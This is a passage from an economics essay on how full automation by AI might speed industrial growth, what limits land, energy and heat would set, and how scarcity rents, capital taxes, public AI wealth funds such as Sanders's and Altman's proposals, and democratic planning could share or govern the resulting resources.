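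In the technical series, an economy run on solar power with four hours of battery storage doubles in about 1.9 years at 2023 costs. Reinvesting only half of its output would lengthen the doubling time to almost four years, before counting any construction delays. Output would still grow by about 20 per cent a year, far faster than in any rich country today.

Four hours of storage is also too little for a reliable supply, as a reader pointed out in the online discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and Binder agreed. More batteries would make clean power more expensive and growth slower.

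The cost of robots and chips matters more than Binder's essay suggests. He writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, but in his technical tables the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much compute. Both figures assume that plants run around the clock.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines other changes that could speed up growth. Binder removes offices and other things that factories need only because they employ people, allows for cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and considers manufacturing methods from as far back as 1947, when factories used more labour and less equipment. With these changes, his central estimate for the doubling time is four to eight months. This estimate depends on how well old and new methods would fit together, whereas the tables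 for today's industry are based on methods already in use.

### From today's economy to an automated one

Existing industry could not immediately grow this fast, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition with 71 sectors and an imaginary planner who directs all investment while keeping consumption at today's level. With plants running around the clock, production of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities grow much more slowly, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment to expand.

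If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If they save 30 per cent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year. These periods begin when full automation becomes possible, so they do not predict growth from 2026 onwards.

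Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Investors would compete for machinery and building workers, and would build robots and factories from materials that might otherwise have become consumer goods. Idle plants would reopen, and factories might employ more people for a time. Fukuyama complains of too much money and too few goods, so an early price rise would fit both views.

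The price rise could be a political problem. Households would pay more for cars and houses several years before they saw much benefit, and might vote for limits on construction. A government could limit the increase by reserving some capacity for consumer goods, but the automated sector would then grow more slowly.

The model may also miss shortages of particular products. Another reader in the online discussion asked whether advanced chips would hold back growth, since they have a complicated supply chain and long lead times. Binder was sceptical because chips are a small part of the equipment that industry needs, but he acknowledged that he had not looked at them in detail. Even a small input can limit growth if nothing can replace it.

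### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Automation would probably arrive in steps, and people might do much of the physical work at first. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch them through cameras and microphones, give each one advice, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold:

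- More productive workers could double it, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run firms could triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- More manual workers could double it again, as people whose office jobs have gone move into physical work.

These factors multiply to 12, which the note rounds to about 10, but that looks too high. Binder reports in his third part that a leading US plant typically produces about 50 per cent more than the average from the same inputs. He treats only a third of the gap between good and bad plants as closable by AI, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. On his figures, better management would add perhaps a sixth to output rather than triple it.

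Better workers would also need more materials and equipment. If a steel mill already runs its furnaces at full capacity, doubling its skilled workforce will not double its output. A tenfold gain is plausible only where labour remains the limiting factor throughout the increase. The estimate also depends on workers accepting constant monitoring, which unions or legislators might refuse.

In the second stage, robots in factories make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. One of their methods compares what factories produce with the value of their equipment. US manufacturing yields roughly $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital, which suggests doubling in about two years. They expect round-the-clock operation and better management to shorten this. Their agreement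 with Binder adds less support than an independent estimate would, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the method.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things on a tiny scale. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats to argue that the fastest doubling times might be days or weeks. These animals show that matter can organise itself that quickly, but they are weak evidence that anyone could build an industrial economy on the same principle, because they don't produce industrial materials such as steel.

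### Tasks that resist automation

If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, a few tasks that machines cannot do could hold back everything else. Binder replies that people who lost their jobs could move into those tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before industry ran short of workers. If they had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings.

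The reply assumes that people can move to wherever industry needs them. Some could retrain quickly, but accountants could not all become electricians within a year. Extra workers also cannot help with tasks reserved for particular people. Having ten times as many people looking for work does not enable a planning committee to decide ten times as many applications.

Fukuyama's point about trial and error applies less to Binder's basic calculation, in which industry copies existing factories and the only new products needed are capable robots and the AI to run them. Developing those robots would still take many physical trials, which could delay the start of rapid growth.

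### Ores, fuels, land and heat

Binder's technical series examines whether raw materials would run out. Oil would be the first serious problem. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate.

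Most metals are less of a constraint. Copper ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would have to use 0.25 per cent ore and need twice as much mining equipment for each tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper no longer forms separate grains in the rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors would be bulkier. If all mining and drilling needed five times as much equipment, the doubling time would rise from about 11 to 17 months.

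These calculations answer part of Fukuyama's objection, but the capital tables count equipment and buildings, not land. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts the world's present power use at 18 terawatts and the output of solar panels covering all land at 6,000 terawatts. Power use would have to double just over eight times to reach that level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher limit of about 3,000 times present energy capture, which allows between 11 and 12 doublings.

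Nobody would agree to cover all land with solar panels. Covering 1 per cent of it, an area about the size of Mongolia, would supply about 60 terawatts on Binder's figures. That is a little over three times the present supply, or fewer than two doublings. How far a solar-powered economy could grow would therefore depend heavily on how much land citizens would give up.

Heat sets another limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use doubled seven times from today's level, and the energy came from nuclear or fossil power, it would release about 4.5 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with a net warming effect from human activity of about 3 watts per square metre now. Solar panels add much less heat, since sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb more sunlight than the bare ground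 would.

Physical limits thus allow a few very fast doublings, but at one doubling a year an economy would reach the limits on land and heat within a decade or so. Fukuyama is right that rapid growth could not last long on one planet, but Binder's case requires it to last only until industry is many times larger.

### Permits and demand

The fast scenarios largely leave out the rules that citizens have made. In the third part of the series, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delay. He also ignores the years that buyers wait for turbines and transformers, reasoning that the wait comes from a backlog of orders rather than the time it takes to build the equipment. More factories could shorten that backlog, but they would not by themselves make a vote on a power line happen sooner.

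Binder's one-sector model of delay gives a sense of how much this matters. If L is the delay in years and λ is the growth rate without it, the actual rate g satisfies:

g = λe^(−gL)

With a one-year doubling time, λ is 0.69. A five-year delay on every machine and building would cut g to about 0.22 and lengthen the doubling time to about three years. American power projects now spend roughly five years in grid queues, though most machines face no such wait. Long procedures alone would therefore slow an automated economy without preventing rapid growth, whereas a refusal removes the site altogether.

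Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, since companies could move to a more permissive state or country. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, similarly argue that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only with lasting international coordination. They reviewed nine counterarguments and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 per cent in a year, much slower than Binder's maximum.

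People might also not want so many goods. Coyle makes a related criticism, that few researchers studying the economics of AI ask what the extra productivity is for. One reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But poor households cannot buy those goods without income, so need alone would not create the demand. Owners could keep building factories for their own purposes, including military competition, even if consumers had enough.

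### Early evidence

Ordinary growth figures will not settle the disagreement soon, because Binder's forecast applies only after machines can do all the work that industrial production requires. Slow growth before then would not refute it. Figures for machinery, power and robots would be more informative, particularly in industries that have already automated most of their work.

| Measure | Recent figure | What Binder's forecast implies after full automation |
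|---|---|---|
| World electricity | demand growing by less than 4 per cent a year | US supply grows by an average of about 19 per cent a year over the first four years |
| Number of robots | last doubling took six years | doubles about once a year |
| Machinery's share of US output | 1.1 per cent | rises towards 17 per cent |
| AI-assisted software | 180 per cent more commits, 30 per cent more releases | not part of the forecast, but the gap should close as machines take over review and release |

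Machinery production should respond first, because in Binder's model it can double within months, while electricity takes years. If robots capable of the work were available and companies had the money to buy them, but machinery output still grew by only a few per cent a year, Binder would probably be wrong about how fast factories can copy themselves. He expects prices to rise while industry is short of machines and fall as new capacity opens, so prices that stayed high after the first few years would suggest a lasting shortage of something that industry could not easily make.

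The cause of a delay would matter as much as its length. Suppose a company built an automated factory in six months but then waited four years for a power line. More transformer factories could shorten the wait if transformers were scarce, but if residents along the route had refused consent, the delay would support Fukuyama's view that politics limits growth.

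## Taxing and sharing the income from scarce resources

One way to govern scarce resources is to allocate them through markets and give the public a share of the income, through taxes or part-ownership. A family that wanted a house on the bay would still have to outbid its rivals, but every citizen would get a share of what it paid. Land and energy would go to the people willing and able to pay most for them, without a planner having to identify those people.

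Much of the income from scarce resources is scarcity rent, which owners receive because the supply is limited. A farmer who drains a wet field and then charges more for it earns a return on the work. But if a developer offers ten times the old price because the field is next to a large substation, the farmer has done nothing to earn the increase. A tax on drainage would discourage some farmers from draining their fields, while a tax on the value of the location would not reduce the amount of land near the substation.

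### Whether scarcity rents would rise

Cheap automated goods might seem certain to push rents up, because people would have more money left to spend on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, proves that rents could also fall. In Song's model, people start with a general-purpose resource, which they can consume directly or turn into automated goods. They also compete for something in fixed supply, such as land. The total rent on the fixed good is then:

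rent = (β/γ)(M − qX)

- M is the total amount of the general-purpose resource.
- q is how much of that resource it takes to make one automated good, and it falls as automation improves.
- X is the number of automated goods people buy, so qX is their total spending on them.
- β is the weight people give to the fixed good, and γ the weight they give to consuming the general-purpose resource directly.

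The identity holds because, under the preferences Song assumes, spending on the fixed good is always β/γ times direct consumption of the general-purpose resource. Direct consumption is M − qX, the amount of the resource not used for automated goods. When automated goods use less of the resource, people consume more of it directly and bid more for land.

Suppose M is 100 and β equals γ, so that rent is simply 100 minus spending on automated goods.

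| Situation | Cost of one automated good | Number bought | Spending on automated goods | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Demand grows a little | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Demand grows tenfold | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| Demand rebounds strongly | 0.1 | 700 | 70 | 30 |

The same fall in cost can raise rent by half, leave it unchanged or halve it, depending on how quickly people tire of having more of what has become cheaper. Most people can eat only so much, so cheaper food would leave them more to spend on land, but they might go on wanting better medical care for a long time.

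Song tests this by raising productivity 100,000-fold in a simulation where the price of the fixed good can never exceed 10. The price rises by 7.1 if people tire quickly of automated goods and falls by 3.7 if they tire slowly. All of Song's figures come from simulations, not economic data.

The model has perfect competition and one good whose supply never responds to price. If high rents led a city to build upwards, the supply of homes would grow and rents would rise less. A monopoly could also keep automated goods expensive after their cost had fallen, and the income would then go to its shareholders instead of landowners.

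A more serious problem for physical resources is that automated goods in the basic model use no land, while real ones need sites, power and minerals. A strong rebound in demand for machine reasoning would lead owners of new data centres to bid against everyone else for these resources. Rents on land with a grid connection could then rise in the case where the basic model predicts a fall.

Song treats compute separately and finds that owning a fixed stock of it does not always bring a lasting income. In one simulation, better technology lets the same chips do more and more work while demand stays constant, and the rent on compute falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, the chips cap total output and demand always exceeds the cap, so the rent rises from 446 to 607. A government that relied on taxing compute could lose most of that revenue if chips stopped limiting output.

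### Who gets the scarce good

Rents also affect how much of a scarce good each person can get, because owners receive the rent and can spend it. When β equals γ, a person's share of the fixed good is the average of their share of purchasing power from other sources and their share of the fixed asset. Someone with 2 per cent of that purchasing power and no land can therefore use 1 per cent of the land.

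Dividing land ownership more equally usually reduces inequality in this model, but not always. Suppose Ada has 80 per cent of the purchasing power and 20 per cent of the land, and Ben has the reverse. Each can use half the land. If a reform splits ownership of the land equally, Ada can use 65 per cent of it and Ben 35 per cent. In practice, wealthy people tend to have more of both purchasing power and land, which makes it more likely that such a reform would reduce inequality.

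Governments can also share the benefits in cash or in kind. Song finds that cash leaves recipients at least as well off, by their own judgement, as direct provision would, because they can spend it on whatever they like. Providing a good directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of it. A city that wanted each household to have 100 litres of water a day would do better to supply the water than to send money that some households might spend on rent.

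### Capital's share of income

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that nearly all income would go to the owners of capital under full automation. They define capital to include machines and buildings as well as land. The essay takes its title from a book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who held that wealth concentrates indefinitely unless governments redistribute it.

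Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as hammers become more plentiful, each one loses value and workers' labour gains value. This has kept the capital share, the part of total income paid to owners of productive assets, between about 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries. But a robot that needs no worker stays useful however many other robots there are.

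Suppose workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. If machines can produce without human labour, each doubling of the stock of machines could double the owners' income. After five doublings, the owners earn 1,280. Workers still earn 60, but their share of total income has fallen from 60 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The owners' share can therefore approach 100 per cent without any fall in wages.

Ownership of American companies is already very unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer families who do have assets usually own a modest house, which would contribute little to production in an economy of robot factories.

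Inequality could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save a larger share of their income and get better returns. Many fast-growing firms sell shares only to large private investors. Trammell and Patel report that privately held firms owned 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and own 19 per cent today. A person who spent a fortune would have no wage from which to rebuild it.

Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, with higher rates on large fortunes and particularly on large inheritances. A tax on spending could equalise what people consume, but a few people would still own the machines and hold the power that comes with owning them. They accept that taxing capital would discourage saving. This would do more harm than it does today, because less saving would slow growth for as long as capital drove it.

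### Capital flight

A country that taxes capital more than others do may lose capital to them. Suppose investors hold equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investors cannot easily move existing factories, but they can put all their new investment in the other country. If capital returns 5 per cent a year and owners reinvest everything, the low-tax country will take more than eight years to hold twice as much capital as the high-tax one. If capital returns 100 per cent a year, as it might in an economy that doubled every year, the low-tax country will hold three times as much after one year.

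Trammell and Patel give two further reasons why full automation would make capital more mobile. Factories without workers could operate in places with few people or little education, and some could operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

Governments might agree on a common tax, but enforcement would become harder. In 2010 the United States forced Switzerland to weaken its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that did not cooperate. Tax havens are easy to threaten today because their economies are small. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it.

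This argument assumes that robot factories can be built almost anywhere, which is not yet true of data centres. A developer who has waited years for a grid connection is unlikely to abandon it over a moderate tax. While suitable sites are scarce, governments that control them can tax the capital on them more heavily than Trammell and Patel's account implies. That advantage would shrink if power stations became quick to build everywhere.

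### Whether a capital tax would hurt workers

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects to both the forecast and the remedy. He accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent. But he argues that it can reach 100 per cent only if people are worse than machines at every task or capital keeps growing without limit.

Unlimited growth requires returns that always stay above what investors demand. Albrecht suggests that savers want 3 to 5 per cent a year for waiting to spend their money. Returns must also cover the replacement of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete, and fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, it must earn at least 33 per cent before anyone buys more of it. Land or energy shortages could eventually push returns below that level and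 stop accumulation.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 5 per cent after tax, and the government takes half of all returns. New machines must then earn 10 per cent before tax, so savers invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. Savers still receive their 5 per cent, but workers have fewer machines to work with and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because people can spend their money instead of investing it.

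This argument is strong for an economy that still depends on workers and has settled into slow growth, but much weaker if growth is explosive. If machines returned 100 per cent a year, taxing half of that would leave owners with 50 per cent, and few would stop investing. Albrecht also concentrates on the wages workers would lose, but the government could pay them the tax revenue. As wages became a smaller part of people's income, those payments would matter more and the lost wages less.

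Albrecht mentions another option, raised by the economist Basil Halperin, which is to tax consumption or something in fixed supply, such as land. A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

### The ceiling on resource taxes

Trammell and Patel agree that governments should tax natural resources more heavily than machines, since a tax on resources neither shrinks the supply nor drives it abroad. But they doubt it could do much about inequality. If an acre earns its owner $100 a year, a $100 tax takes all of that income, and nobody would want to own the acre if the tax were higher. Revenue from resource taxes therefore cannot exceed the income that resources earn, which they put at about 5 per cent of world income.

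In a country where income averages $80,000 a person, sharing out the 5 per cent that comes from resources would give each person at most $4,000 a year. If the economy became ten times larger and the resource share stayed the same, the maximum would be $40,000. Payments could therefore be very large even with a ceiling on the resource share of income, although the other 95 per cent could still go mostly to people who owned machines.

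In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also supports resource taxes as an efficient source of revenue but not as a cure for inequality. He argues that in a world as rich as the one Trammell and Patel describe, a very small tax would let everyone live in great comfort. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies. He worries about inequality mainly because very rich people can turn their money into political power, and a comfortable income for everyone else would not prevent that.

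Mowshowitz also doubts Trammell and Patel's assumptions. He says their conclusion follows if people still own the capital, courts still enforce their claims and governments can still collect taxes after machines surpass human ability, but he sees little reason to expect all of that. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, most capital might eventually belong to them, and a tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy.

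The 5 per cent figure describes an economy where labour is still scarce, so it may be a poor guide to one where labour is abundant. In the first section's example of a town, electricity's share of income jumped from zero to 100 per cent when reasoning became abundant. A real economy could build more power stations, and the rise in the resource share would depend on how fast it could build them.

Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 per cent once solar panels and factories fill the world, but think this may be a long way off. By Binder's estimates, an economy doubling every year would face serious land limits within about a decade.

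The share is also higher if it includes city land, which gets most of its value from the people nearby. Trammell and Patel leave this out of their 5 per cent because residents and businesses could in principle move elsewhere together. They seldom do, so for now a city can raise more from its land than the ceiling suggests.

Norway shows that a government can tax a resource heavily without driving producers away. It takes 78 per cent of the profits from oil and gas production, and companies still drill there because the oil cannot move. The state lets them deduct their investment costs, so the tax falls mainly on the rent, which is what remains after those costs. Rent is harder to assess for other resources. A farm, for example, is sold as a whole, so a tax office has to estimate how much of the price comes from the soil and how much from the irrigation system.

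### How Alaska's and Norway's funds work

A public wealth fund is a pool of assets that a state holds for its citizens. It turns temporary income, such as oil revenue, into investments that can keep producing income after the oil runs out.

Alaskans created their Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals goes into the fund, and the state may not spend the principal. The governor appoints the trustees who oversee its investments. Each year the legislature decides how much of the earnings to pay out as dividends and how much to spend on public services, and the governor can veto part of the payment. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

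The Alaska Permanent Fund had more than $89 billion in assets and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the official summary of a US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so the payments came to less than 1 per cent of the fund's value.

Norway's fund is much larger and pays no individual dividends. The state deposits its net income from oil and gas in the fund, and a branch of the central bank invests all of it abroad. Parliament passes the law governing the fund, and the finance ministry sets the investment rules. A political guideline allows governments to spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year through the national budget. The fund was worth around $2 trillion at the end of 2025, so 3 per cent would be about $60 billion, or more than $10,000 for each Norwegian.

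Whether resource income is paid out as cheques or spent on services affects what citizens decide together. Each Alaskan decides individually how to spend the dividend. Norwegians decide through elections whether the money should pay for hospitals or tax cuts, and anyone who disagrees with the majority cannot take their share in cash.

Citizens' power over oil comes from their governments' control of where drilling happens, not from either fund. Alaska leases state land to drillers, and Norway's government licenses its offshore fields and owns two-thirds of Equinor, the main oil company. Both governments could refuse to open a new field even without a fund. A dividend may make refusal less likely, because voters have something to lose when drilling stops.

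### The 2026 proposals for AI wealth funds

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its April 2026 paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where the first money would come from, according to a passage quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Tech Policy Press criticised the mechanisms as vague, and OpenAI calls its own ideas early and exploratory.

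OpenAI's paper also suggests shifting taxes from labour towards capital, including higher taxes on corporate income and on the largest capital gains (Fortune, 2026). The company has its own interests in the paper's proposals, which include faster development of the electricity grid that its data centres depend on (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026).

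Gardels also describes a more specific plan from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Each year, companies above a certain size would give a public fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value. If the payments diluted all shareholders equally and the fund never sold its shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. The public would slowly gain a larger stake in every large company, including any that became important later.

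Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, would impose an immediate one-time tax of half their stock on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. It would cover firms that run data centres or make advanced robots, and its rules against moving offshore would address one form of capital flight. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the government, leaving the existing owners with half of the company.

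The bill's summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, enough for more than $1,000 per American. Cash payments of that size to roughly 340 million people would use up almost all of the $350 billion paid out each year, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. If the companies paid less than 5 per cent of their value in dividends, the fund might have to sell shares to make up the difference, which would reduce its votes.

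Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, though the general idea had supporters in both parties and in the industry. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump spoke in favour of making the public partners in AI companies. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI firms.

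In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about a much smaller transfer. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each American about $6. The idea has spread to Britain, where the member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

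### Income without control

The central objection to all these schemes is that a dividend gives people money without any say in how their society uses its resources. Suppose a company floods a valley by damming a river to power a data centre, and pays every resident $1,000 a year from the profits. The residents are richer, but they had no say in whether to flood the valley.

Money gives people some control over resources. If residents spend their dividends on heating and food, firms have a reason to direct electricity and farmland towards those things. When incomes are fairly equal, markets may serve people's varied wishes better than a vote could. A household can choose a warm house over a large car without persuading its neighbours, while a vote usually imposes one result on everyone.

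This works badly for decisions that people can only make together. No resident can buy a private share of an undammed river, and a family that wants to save the valley would have to outbid the company alone or organise thousands of others to help. Very unequal incomes make this harder, because if one investor can spend as much as a million residents, the residents' purchases will have little effect on who gets the last good site.

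Taxes can influence how people use a resource as well as raise money. A city could charge more for water in a dry year, or tax land that owners leave empty. By changing the rates, voters could influence roughly how much of the resource people used, but owners would still choose what to use it for. A company that valued the water highly enough could pay the tax and keep using it.

An asset can also stop earning income while its owners keep control of it. Song points out that owners may be able to exclude others or influence politics even when an asset earns no rent. In the simulation where the rent on compute falls to almost nothing, a public fund with non-voting shares in the chips would receive almost no income from them, but the holders of the voting shares could still decide what the chips were used for.

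### Votes attached to shares

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes giving the public votes as well as dividends. He argues that voting shares and equal representation on company boards would let the government block harmful decisions and press for better ones. The fund would belong to a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could come from one party.

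With half the votes, the commission could defeat any proposal that needed a majority, such as a plan to build in a drought-stricken region if that came to a vote. To pass a plan of its own, it would need at least one private shareholder or director to agree. Norway has chosen far less control by barring its fund from holding more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company.

American Action Forum objects that the public's directors would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and environmental sustainability even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so. But the reason to give the public votes is that these goals can conflict with profit. If the directors' only duty were to maximise profit, they would usually vote as private owners already do, and the public would gain only its dividend.

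Other objections from American Action Forum are harder to answer. Companies might win contracts through their relationship with the White House instead of the quality of their products, and a government with a stake in existing firms might protect them from new rivals. The commission would also have representatives on the boards of competing companies, all with the same instructions. The bill would forbid the commission to coordinate how these companies compete, but outsiders would find it hard to tell coordination from a shared policy on matters such as where to build.

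Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes in companies overlook their "civic dividends", or benefits beyond the money. The size of those benefits would depend partly on who controls the shares. According to American Action Forum, the Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies. A president's officials may use the shares they control to serve that president's aims, and voters can respond only at the next election.

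Sanders's commission would be somewhat more independent of the president, but voters would have less direct influence over it. A citizen who opposed a particular data centre would have to influence a president or senator, who would influence the choice of commissioners, who would appoint the company directors. Voters in national elections also have many other issues to consider. The company might finish the building before new directors took their seats.

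Public shareholders would also have to consider how their votes would affect their income. Suppose the commission blocked a project that would have earned a company $10 billion. The public's half of the lost profit would be $5 billion, or about $15 per American, and many voters might accept that loss to protect a river. The decision would be harder in a fully automated economy where dividends were most people's only income.

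Even a well-run fund could vote only on what its companies did. The bill covers AI and robotics firms, but most rivers, mines, farms and power lines belong to others. Public directors could stop a data centre company from bidding for a town's electricity, but they could not decide whether that power went to a hospital, a factory or another company's data centre.

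## Planning the use of resources through elected bodies and assemblies

Democratic planning would cover more decisions than a public fund's votes do. Elected bodies or citizens' assemblies would decide what a whole city or country uses its land, energy and machinery for.

Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could plan a modern economy well, and one of the oldest objections is that the calculations are too difficult. Supporters of planning can now reply that abundant machine reasoning removes this obstacle. Computers could find the best way to carry out a plan, and an AI adviser could explain to each voter how the plan would affect their street or heating bill.

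### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a socialist state could not tell whether it was using its resources well. One of his examples was a new railway. A private investor can compare the price of the steel, land and labour with the money the line would earn or save. If the state owned all the steel and land, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices. Engineers could count tonnes and hectares, but they could not tell whether the steel would be worth more somewhere else.

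The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for steel. Factory managers would have to accept that price, use the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. People would still choose their own jobs and decide what to buy.

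In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the main difficulty in planning an economy was obtaining the necessary knowledge, not doing the calculations. Much useful knowledge belongs to particular people in particular places, such as a shipper who knows which vessel is about to sail half-empty. It changes daily and rarely reaches a statistics office. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers everywhere use less of it, though few know what caused the shortage.

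Lange later suggested in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in under a second. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell developed this idea in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They proposed valuing every product by the hours of labour needed to make it. The calculation is much shorter because each product directly uses only a small fraction of the others, and they estimated that a supercomputer of the time could finish it in minutes. Shops would sell goods for labour tokens, and if a product sold for more tokens than the hours of labour it required, planners would increase its production.

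Sales figures would give these planners some of the local knowledge that Hayek had in mind. But labour hours are a poor measure of the resources a product uses when land or electricity is the scarce input, and under full automation they would be almost useless, because nearly everything would take close to zero hours of human work.

### Planning as a linear programme

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed what became linear programming in the late 1930s, while helping a plywood business divide work among its machines. The method works for any scarce input. The planner chooses how much of each thing to make to maximise a goal, without using more of any resource than there is.

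Suppose a town has 60 plots of land and 60 units of electricity. A clinic needs two plots and one unit of electricity, and a workshop needs one plot and two units. If c is the number of clinics, w the number of workshops, and residents value them at a and b points each, the programme is:

maximise ac + bw

subject to 2c + w ≤ 60 (land) and c + 2w ≤ 60 (electricity), with c and w not below zero.

| Residents' values | Clinics | Workshops | Shadow price of a plot | Shadow price of a unit of electricity |
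|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 point, workshop 1 point | 20 | 20 | 1/3 point | 1/3 point |
| Clinic 3 points, workshop 1 point | 30 | 0 | 1.5 points | 0 |
| Clinic 1 point, workshop 3 points | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1.5 points |

The solution includes a shadow price for each resource, which is the gain from one extra unit. The calculation produces these prices without a market, so Kantorovich's method answers Mises's objection in principle. But the prices depend on the goal. When residents decide that a clinic is worth three workshops, half the electricity goes unused and its shadow price falls to zero.

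Voters can also change the limits. If they value both kinds of building equally and keep 12 plots as woodland, the town can complete 36 projects instead of 40. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that limits on pollution can enter a plan in the same way. The computer can calculate that keeping the woodland means four fewer projects, but residents have to decide whether it is worth that much.

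Kantorovich tried to avoid the choice of values by having planners maximise output in fixed proportions, such as three nappies for every towel. But as Shalizi points out, somebody then has to choose the proportions.

### Computing time and the 2026 algorithm

Planning the use of two resources in two buildings is easy, but a national economy has far more to plan. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to a figure Shalizi takes from the economist Alec Nove. Planners also have to decide where each product should go, because a coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk. With only a thousand locations, they would have to choose 12 billion quantities.

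For the best methods of 2012, the guaranteed upper limit on computing time grew roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger could therefore take about 30 billion times as long. If a computer needed one second for 12 million variables, a generous assumption at the time, it would need about a thousand years for 12 billion. Lange's scheme does not avoid this problem, since finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan.

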